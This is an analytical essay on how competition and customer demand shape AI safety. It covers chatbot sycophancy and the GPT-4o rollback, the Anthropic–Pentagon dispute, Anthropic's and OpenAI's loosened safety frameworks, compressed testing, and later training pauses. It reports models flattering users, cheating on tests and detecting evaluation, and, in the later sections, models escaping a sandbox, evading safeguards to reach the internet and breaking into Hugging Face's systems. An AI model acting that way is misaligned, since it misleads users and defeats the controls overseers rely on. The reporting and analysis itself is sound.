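Some of this gap arises because surveys let people flatter themselves or please the interviewer by seeming generous without spending anything. Low market shares also exaggerate the gap, since many shops may not have stocked the ethical product or may have kept it on a low shelf. The coffee experiment avoids both problems, and it found that some people would pay $1 more and others would not. But people who truly care may also have reasons not to pay.

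One reason is inattention. A shopper may take a few seconds to choose a packet of chicken, whereas a survey tells her the number of birds per square metre and asks her to think about it. Many people also know little about how farms work. Footprint (2024) reports that 24 per cent of people in a British survey thought hens in "enriched" cages had as much space as they wanted. Only 20 per cent understood that each hen has about as much room as a sheet of A4 paper. People who believe that caged hens are comfortable have no reason to pay more for cage-free eggs. Chris Fonteijn, the head of ACM, said in 2015 in ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that consumers will pay more for sustainable chicken "as long as they know how it has been produced".

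Another reason is that shoppers may not believe the label. They can't see how a farmer treated a chicken, and a company that has changed nothing can still print a picture of a meadow on the packet. Survey interviewers tell people to assume that the better chicken really is better, so shoppers who doubt the claim may sensibly pay less than they said they would. An independent inspector can narrow this part of the gap. ACM thought that labels consumers trusted, such as Better Life, played a significant role in the Dutch switch.

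People may also think that one purchase changes nothing, which is partly a mistake. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in crates of 20. If a shopper decides not to buy an ordinary chicken, there is roughly a one-in-20 chance that the manager orders one fewer crate, so her decision reduces the order by one bird on average. But if she wants the whole industry to change, she is right that her own purchase will hardly affect it, and she may be willing to pay only if everyone else does too.

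Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, found some evidence that social norms affect what shoppers buy. They reanalysed data from ACM's survey, which had told people whether many or few others chose each product. People were more willing to choose chicken with lower welfare standards when many others had chosen it too. Respondents may have taken popularity as a sign that the chicken tasted good. But if shoppers feel worse about buying cheap chicken once most people have stopped, a survey taken while nearly everyone still buys it will understate what they would pay for higher welfare after a switch. A single supermarket may be too small to change what most people do, so it could lose money on a standard that shoppers would pay for if all supermarkets adopted it together.

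## What users of AI products reward

AI companies get frequent feedback on what users value, because people rate a chatbot's answers, choose between two versions of a reply and decide each day whether to come back. Companies also train their models on some of this feedback, so users' approval can change the product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too much, which showed the risks of training on approval.

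### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users, flatter them or approve of whatever they did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

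OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers to prompts on several measures, such as accuracy and safety, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. El and Zou later produced a similar effect in the laboratory by training models on the approval of simulated audiences.

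Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions.

Users then helped reverse the decision. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many complained the flattery made the model unusable. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the full release, before any court or regulator had time to act. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

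Users pushed OpenAI both toward flattery and away from it within a few days. A thumbs-up takes a second and rewards an answer that feels good at the time, whereas people usually complain only once they have noticed a pattern. They noticed this one quickly because it was crude, but subtler flattery might have taken longer to notice. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, which means overruling what users seem to prefer in the short run.

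### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested at losing the older model's personality. Sam Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In October he announced a version of ChatGPT that could have more of what people had enjoyed about GPT-4o and "act like a friend" if users wanted. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that he said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health.

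The protest showed that customers can reverse a product decision, but it is weaker evidence that they want flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o months earlier, and the protesters may have missed the model's warmth or just been used to it. Users who preferred GPT-5 also had no reason to protest.

### Experiments on flattery

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. In experiments, what people choose differs from what they say they want, much as shoppers' purchases differ from what they say about Fair Trade coffee.

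Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how much 11 AI models flatter users. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

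In one experiment in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised them, those whose chatbot flattered them gave themselves 25 per cent higher ratings for having been in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

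But the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the study didn't compare flattery with balanced advice. It isn't surprising that people would rather go back to a chatbot that flatters them than to one that condemns them, and the difference was only 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed with them. These people tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the one that challenged them were more likely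 to say that it gave the most objective advice.

A large minority therefore wanted something else, and whether they get it may depend on the number of competitors. Suppose that each company must choose one style, and that everyone who didn't pick the flatterer would be content with an impartial chatbot. If there are two companies, both will flatter, because each then gets half the market, and switching to impartiality would leave a company with only 45.4 per cent. If there are three and all of them flatter, each gets a third of the market, so one would do better to switch and take the 45.4 per cent. Competition would then give the minority an impartial chatbot, while most people would still get flattery.

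### How much flattery is enough

These experiments suggest that companies lose users if their chatbots are too blunt. That doesn't mean companies would gain users by making their chatbots more flattering than they already are.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave people one of four versions of the same model: the ordinary model, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to flatter to different degrees. They also tested the versions with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version scored 81.9 per cent, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the most flattering one 8.7 per cent.

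But people who discussed politics or drafted emails with the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Users rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, though each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed a small difference. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot and others a more flattering version. People found the flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models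 from 17 companies. All gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be about as flattering as most users like. That is better than a race towards ever more flattery, but if a company makes its model more candid, users may rate it lower.

It is less clear that this level of flattery does much harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot generally moved away from their first inclination. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, and decisions with a right answer became slightly more accurate. The chatbot still gave people useful information, and they may have learned to discount its flattery. With the more flattering version, the gap barely narrowed. Cheng and colleagues studied personal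 quarrels, in which people may find flattery harder to discount, but they didn't compare using a chatbot with not using one.

The participants in that study may also not have recognized the flattery. They called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. If users mistake flattery for an honest opinion, their choices don't show that they want flattery, and better information could change what the market rewards.

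### Downloads after the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 many users reacted to a dispute over military use of AI that did not affect their own conversations. On Friday 27 February Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon blacklisted it, after it refused to let the American military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced its own Pentagon deal. By Saturday Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

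*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on that Saturday as on the day before. Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60 per cent.

But ChatGPT lost few of its users. The number of Americans using it each day fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

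Altman nevertheless responded within days. He wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of American citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He may have been responding to the press and his own staff as well as to customers. Still, users objected to how a product might affect other people, and the company changed its terms.

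### A brief spike or a lasting shift?

The table shows each app's estimated share of the Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day. Most of the figures come from the app-data company Apptopia, in Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and its May and June editions. The February figure for ChatGPT comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
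|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | about 17% | – |

Claude kept growing for months after news coverage of the dispute faded, so the growth was more than a brief protest. But its share had already more than doubled between January and February, and it had become much better at keeping new users. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* quotes an Apptopia executive who took this as a sign that people found the product useful. The dispute probably led many people to try Claude, and many of them probably stayed because the product was good.

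Claude's gain looks more temporary by another measure. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March but fell from 2.91 to 2.66 per cent in April (TechRadar, 2026).

There is little sign that the dispute did ChatGPT lasting damage. Its share had been falling by about 2.5 percentage points a month since August 2025, and the decline slowed to about 2 points a month in March and April. The Algorithmic Bridge called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. About 66 per cent of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT by May, up from 58 per cent in January.

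These users gave up very little to act on their values. Downloading a free app is easier than paying $1 more for coffee, and people who bought a Claude subscription got a good chatbot for their money. They were also responding to a simple, widely reported public refusal. Anthropic loosened its own safety framework in the same month, a change that was much harder for users to follow, and its app kept growing.

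### Business and government customers

The Pentagon was a customer too, and it used its buying power to demand fewer limits. When Anthropic refused, OpenAI took the work, as the replacement logic predicts. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, although a second case was still pending. Even when a court stops a government from punishing a cautious supplier, it can't easily make the government want to buy from one.

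Private companies have more reason to pay for safety, since a chatbot that misleads their customers can damage their reputation, as in Tsoy's model. Apptopia notes that Claude has a much larger share of the business market than of consumer apps. This is consistent with a demand for safety, but businesses may just think Claude writes better code.

A developer's caution can also inconvenience its business customers. When OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026 because of its newest model's hacking abilities, some companies lost access in the middle of their work without warning, Voss reports. A buyer who cares most about uninterrupted service might prefer a supplier that pauses less often.

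Voss advises companies to treat rushed safety testing as a risk when they choose a model. If companies paid more for independently tested models, or required such testing in their contracts, that would be good evidence of demand for safety. But these contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to say how much businesses will pay for safety beyond the reliability they need for their own work.

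### Harm to people other than the user

Flattery can hurt people who don't use the chatbot. In the experiment on personal conflicts, it made users less likely to apologize to the other person, whom the flattering chatbot also mentioned less often. The satisfied user gives a good rating, but the company gets no feedback from the other person.

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was widely criticised because people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Grok's share of the American app market still reached a record 15.2 per cent that month, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Some users may have left in disgust, but more joined. Grok's share fell to 13.5 per cent in March, when Claude's jumped, but no evidence links the fall to the images. The people in the images were not the customers, so they could not punish xAI by leaving.

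Children may enjoy chatbot conversations that harm them, and parents often can't see those conversations. Voss reports that internal documents leaked in August 2025 showed Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Parents were unlikely to discover this rule by trying the product. A year later, Meta AI was the second most used chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7 per cent of daily users, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Any adults who avoided it because of the leak were too few to stop its growth.

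### The Meta settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to a large settlement with American states over children's use of Facebook and Instagram. The published terms cover social media, not chatbots, but the case is a useful example of legal action finally changing a product that its young users found hard to stop using.

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. State attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. Meanwhile, Meta added safety features, but Ortutay and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press report that some former employees and child-safety experts dismissed them as being for show. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

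Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states and several territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing. The judge approved the main settlement within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

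Under the settlement, users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Parental control matters because few teenagers had chosen such limits for themselves. The states said that hardly any used "Take a Break", an earlier Instagram feature that encouraged them to close the app. Meta must also hide like counts from users under 18 and let an independent auditor check its compliance.

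Some of the settlement's terms depend on what Meta's rivals do. If other social media platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Ortutay and Chan report that Meta pays about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount.

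The race argument helps explain these terms. If Meta alone limits teenagers to one hour a day, they can spend the rest of the evening on TikTok, and Meta loses advertising revenue without doing them much good.

The offer may also be less generous than it looks. YouTube and TikTok have little reason to agree to pay several billion dollars, so Meta may never have to pay its conditional share. Even the full $17.1 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits could cost Meta more than the payments if teenagers spend less time looking at advertisements as a result.

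## When AI companies loosened their safety commitments

Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps only after states took it to court. AI companies' promises about catastrophic risks are mostly voluntary, so a company can weaken them when it likes. OpenAI weakened some of its promises in 2025 and Anthropic did so in 2026, and both mentioned their rivals when explaining why.

That isn't enough to blame competition, which may be only an excuse. Timing is better evidence, because if competition forced the change, a rival should have moved first or been about to. Other causes may also fit. A government may have pressured the company, or its leaders may fear losing to another country. Its safety tests may have given unclear results, or it may honestly have changed its mind about the risk. It helps to ask which of the company's reasons would remain if it had no rivals.

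### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the framework as a public promise not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that make the risk acceptable. The framework set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and matched each threshold with safeguards. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause the training. If it could not make a model already on sale safe enough, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model.

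Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic used the same replacement logic, reasoning that its own model would then add only a little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and to press the American government to regulate.

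*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that in 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

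Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains a general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table compares what Anthropic promised to do, in each version, if its safeguards were not ready.

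| Anthropic's situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| At least one close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, or lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

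Only the last row describes a race. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* also takes full care only if it is far enough ahead.

The egg farm example helps explain why a company might make such a conditional promise. Suppose each farmer publicly promises not to use cages, and breaking the promise would cost him $2,000 a month in lost reputation. If his neighbour keeps the standard, he now makes more by keeping it too ($10,000 a month instead of $9,000). If his neighbour drops it, he still makes more by dropping it ($5,000 instead of $4,000). A farmer who foresaw that he would break an unconditional promise if his neighbour did might prefer to promise to avoid cages only as long as his neighbour does.

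### Anthropic's reasons

In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

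Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so the timing doesn't show that a rival forced the change. Competition may still have been a cause, because a competitive race can begin with fear of what rivals may do. But Anthropic acted on a forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check than a rival's product launch.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also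 blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Most of these difficulties would remain if Anthropic had no rivals. Biological tests would be just as hard to interpret, and foreign spies just as hard to keep out. But the company could then wait for better tests and security, perhaps for years, without anyone overtaking it. Competition gave it a much stronger reason not to wait. A monopolist might also be too impatient to wait, as in the race model with a single firm, but it would have less justification for going ahead.

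Pressure from the Pentagon is a weaker explanation. Although the new policy appeared in the same week that Anthropic lost its military contract, that dispute was about military uses of Claude, which the revised policy did not address. The wider political climate probably mattered more. If Anthropic had expected a law binding every developer, it would have had less to fear from keeping its promise.

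Williams and Freund mention another reason that has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have had to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work. It therefore had an incentive not to declare this, and it also judged its own tests. A strict rule can make a company less honest if the company decides when the rule applies.

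### Critics and defenders of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, so the promise discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and explains why it went ahead anyway. They also worry about the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Some may now weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

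Anthropic did promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on in public. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that finds a better safeguard at a similar cost. These measures made Williams and Freund more favourable to the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances.

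Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to this explanation. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that AI companies spent years stalling regulation, so "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had tried to turn their voluntary promises into law.

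A company that blames competition is harder to believe if it opposes binding rules for everyone. The Staffordshire potters, who said that competition prevented them from protecting children, asked Parliament for a law. In its new policy, Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is taking some steps towards this, but fewer than its own argument requires.

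Competition seems to be part of the real explanation, since it is hard to see why else Anthropic would tie its promises so closely to its rivals' safeguards. But the evidence is about what Anthropic expected rivals to do, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised not to release such models without strong safeguards. But it said it might lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer released a model that posed that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did.

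OpenAI set several conditions. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the rival had done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said this last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

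The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than a rival's would slow such a race but might not stop it. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 40 per cent, OpenAI could lower its own to 41 per cent. If the rival then dropped to 20 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 21. But if both companies followed the rule, neither could lower its safeguards to or below the other's level, so the race would need at least one company without such a rule. Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no such minimum.

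The requirement not to increase overall risk could be stricter than it looks. A terrorist who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second, so a second company that drops its protections may add little to the risk of deliberate misuse. This reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If each of two careless companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of danger, so an honest reading of the requirement would let the company relax its protection against misuse more easily than its protection against models that act on their own. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about whether their own company meets the requirement.

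Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. They quoted the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). That version first says that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" and gives the conditions in the next sentence. The critics had a point, because rivals can infer from even a well-guarded exception that OpenAI may not keep strict requirements on its own. The clause is also the clearest case of a company giving competition as its reason, since it would have no purpose without rivals. As in Anthropic's case, though, OpenAI was preparing for something a rival might do.

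Another change in the same framework fits the race argument less well. OpenAI had previously tested models for their ability to persuade people, partly because they might spread disinformation. According to Fortune, the new framework made such testing voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through rules for using its products, such as a ban on political campaigning. OpenAI changed its mind about which risks belong in the framework, and a company without rivals could have done the same. But dropping a test also saves time, so competition may still have played a part.

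### Less time for testing

A company can also become less careful by spending less time on tests. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had since made its safety reviews much shorter.

OpenAI gave a technical reason for testing differently. It said in its framework that new methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It would still run slower studies with human experts to check the automated results. If the automated tests are good, a review can become shorter without becoming worse. But automation can't speed up work such as Anthropic's laboratory trial, which depended on people doing experiments.

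Without rivals, OpenAI could still have improved its models this quickly, but it would have had less reason to release each one immediately. Suppose a new model stays ahead of its rivals for eight weeks. If the company spends two more weeks on testing, it loses a quarter of that first-mover advantage. When models stayed ahead for a year, the same delay would have used up less than 4 per cent of their lead.

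By July 2026 some outside testers were also complaining that companies were giving them far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so they could not run large tests in the time they had.

The testers had other problems that more time would not solve. Bigger tests need more computing power, which costs money. A harder test of hacking ability might need security flaws that nobody has published, and one testing company said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and detect when they are being tested. These problems would exist even if one company had the whole market, but when rivals release models faster, testers have less time to deal with them.

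Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, instead blamed the short deadlines and limited access on testers' dependence on the companies. Because companies let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". The credit rating agencies similarly depended on the companies whose bonds they rated. If Chan is right, a legal right of access for testers could improve testing even if competition stayed just as fierce.

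Adding time before release would also come too late to prevent some harms. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer could use it. He and others want outside testing to begin during training. This would ease some of the pressure around the release date, but companies would have to show outsiders their models much earlier.

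### A disputed report about OpenAI's safety team

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company has loosened its safety commitments. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says that they all report to its head of safety and that the preparedness team still exists.

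Even if the Financial Times is right, competition is not the obvious cause. The reported reason was that OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public. Investors may want a simpler company, as they want a faster one, because it has to compete for customers, but a monopolist preparing to sell shares might also simplify its teams. The new arrangement may not be less safe either, since specialists who work alongside the engineers can sometimes do more than a separate team. The main worry is that nobody below the head of safety may now see all the risks together.

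### What experts expect

Expert opinion is weaker evidence than these documents, because most experts can't see inside the companies either, but it can show whether people who study the subject take the race argument seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

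The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and above the other risks. They put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent (margin of error 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

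The experts were more hopeful about a future with practical safety measures. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that future, but competition's chance fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. They apparently don't think competition makes moderate precautions useless.

We shouldn't rely heavily on these numbers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the others more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be nearly 90 per cent. The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but some of their estimates may also be too high.

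The study also can't show whether competition makes companies careless, because Saeri and colleagues assumed that it does when they described the risk. They described a race for advantage that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who doubted this could give the risk a low score, but the survey had no separate question about the link. The description also includes races between states, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of America and China.

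The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes the more cautious claim that competition may put companies that invest heavily in safety at a disadvantage. This is a judgement about incentives, and the size of the disadvantage could vary a great deal. Claude gained users quickly in 2026, while Anthropic had a reputation for caution, so the disadvantage was not large enough to stop a careful company from growing. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was much more visible to users than its model testing.

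### Why a changed document is not yet changed conduct

In both written policies, the company loosened a promise for a situation that it did not say had arisen. Both companies were worried about careless rivals, and each kept the right to decide when a rival had been careless enough for the looser terms to apply. This is hard to judge from outside, because a developer knows much less about its rivals' safeguards than about its own. A company that mistook a careful rival for a careless one could lower its standards without good reason.

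But neither change lowered any safeguard on the day it took effect. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It weakened its promise to add stronger ones later. For example, it now lists security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model as a recommendation for the whole industry. The new wording changes what Anthropic does only if the old wording would have stopped a future model. Even then, Anthropic might have used the old footnote to go ahead.

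A company can also change its behaviour without changing its policy. If the policy lists the required tests but not how long they must take, the company can cut them from weeks to days. The reports about testing time are therefore more direct evidence of changed behaviour than the new clauses are, although the reports rely on unnamed testers and don't show how much the shorter tests reduced safety.

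Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its own framework, this time because of the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. OpenAI had earlier written an exception for careless rivals, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter monitoring and security, and a temporary slowdown in training.

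Both policies should at least make it easier to notice if a company lowers its standards because of a rival. OpenAI has to announce that it has done so. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are also dangerous, it has to publish a report that compares its safeguards with theirs and describes what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report. Such an announcement or report would be much stronger evidence for the race argument than a clause that allows a company to lower its standards.

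## When AI companies held back

In the year Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it twice held back a model when no law required it to, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training. A simple account of AI companies racing each other doesn't predict this. If every delay lost customers to a rival, a company would wait only when its rivals waited too or when a law required it.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Main cost to the company | What prompted it |
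|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model | Sales to everyone outside a chosen group | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Slower training, and lost access for some business customers | A model escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A halt to work on those models | A model reached the internet |
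| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | No incident, according to its chief executive |

### The four delays

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The argument that a rival will supply whatever one firm withholds is weak in such a case, because an attacker whom Anthropic turned away probably couldn't immediately buy the same ability elsewhere. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

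OpenAI has paused training after its own controls failed. Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A month later another model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output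 within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

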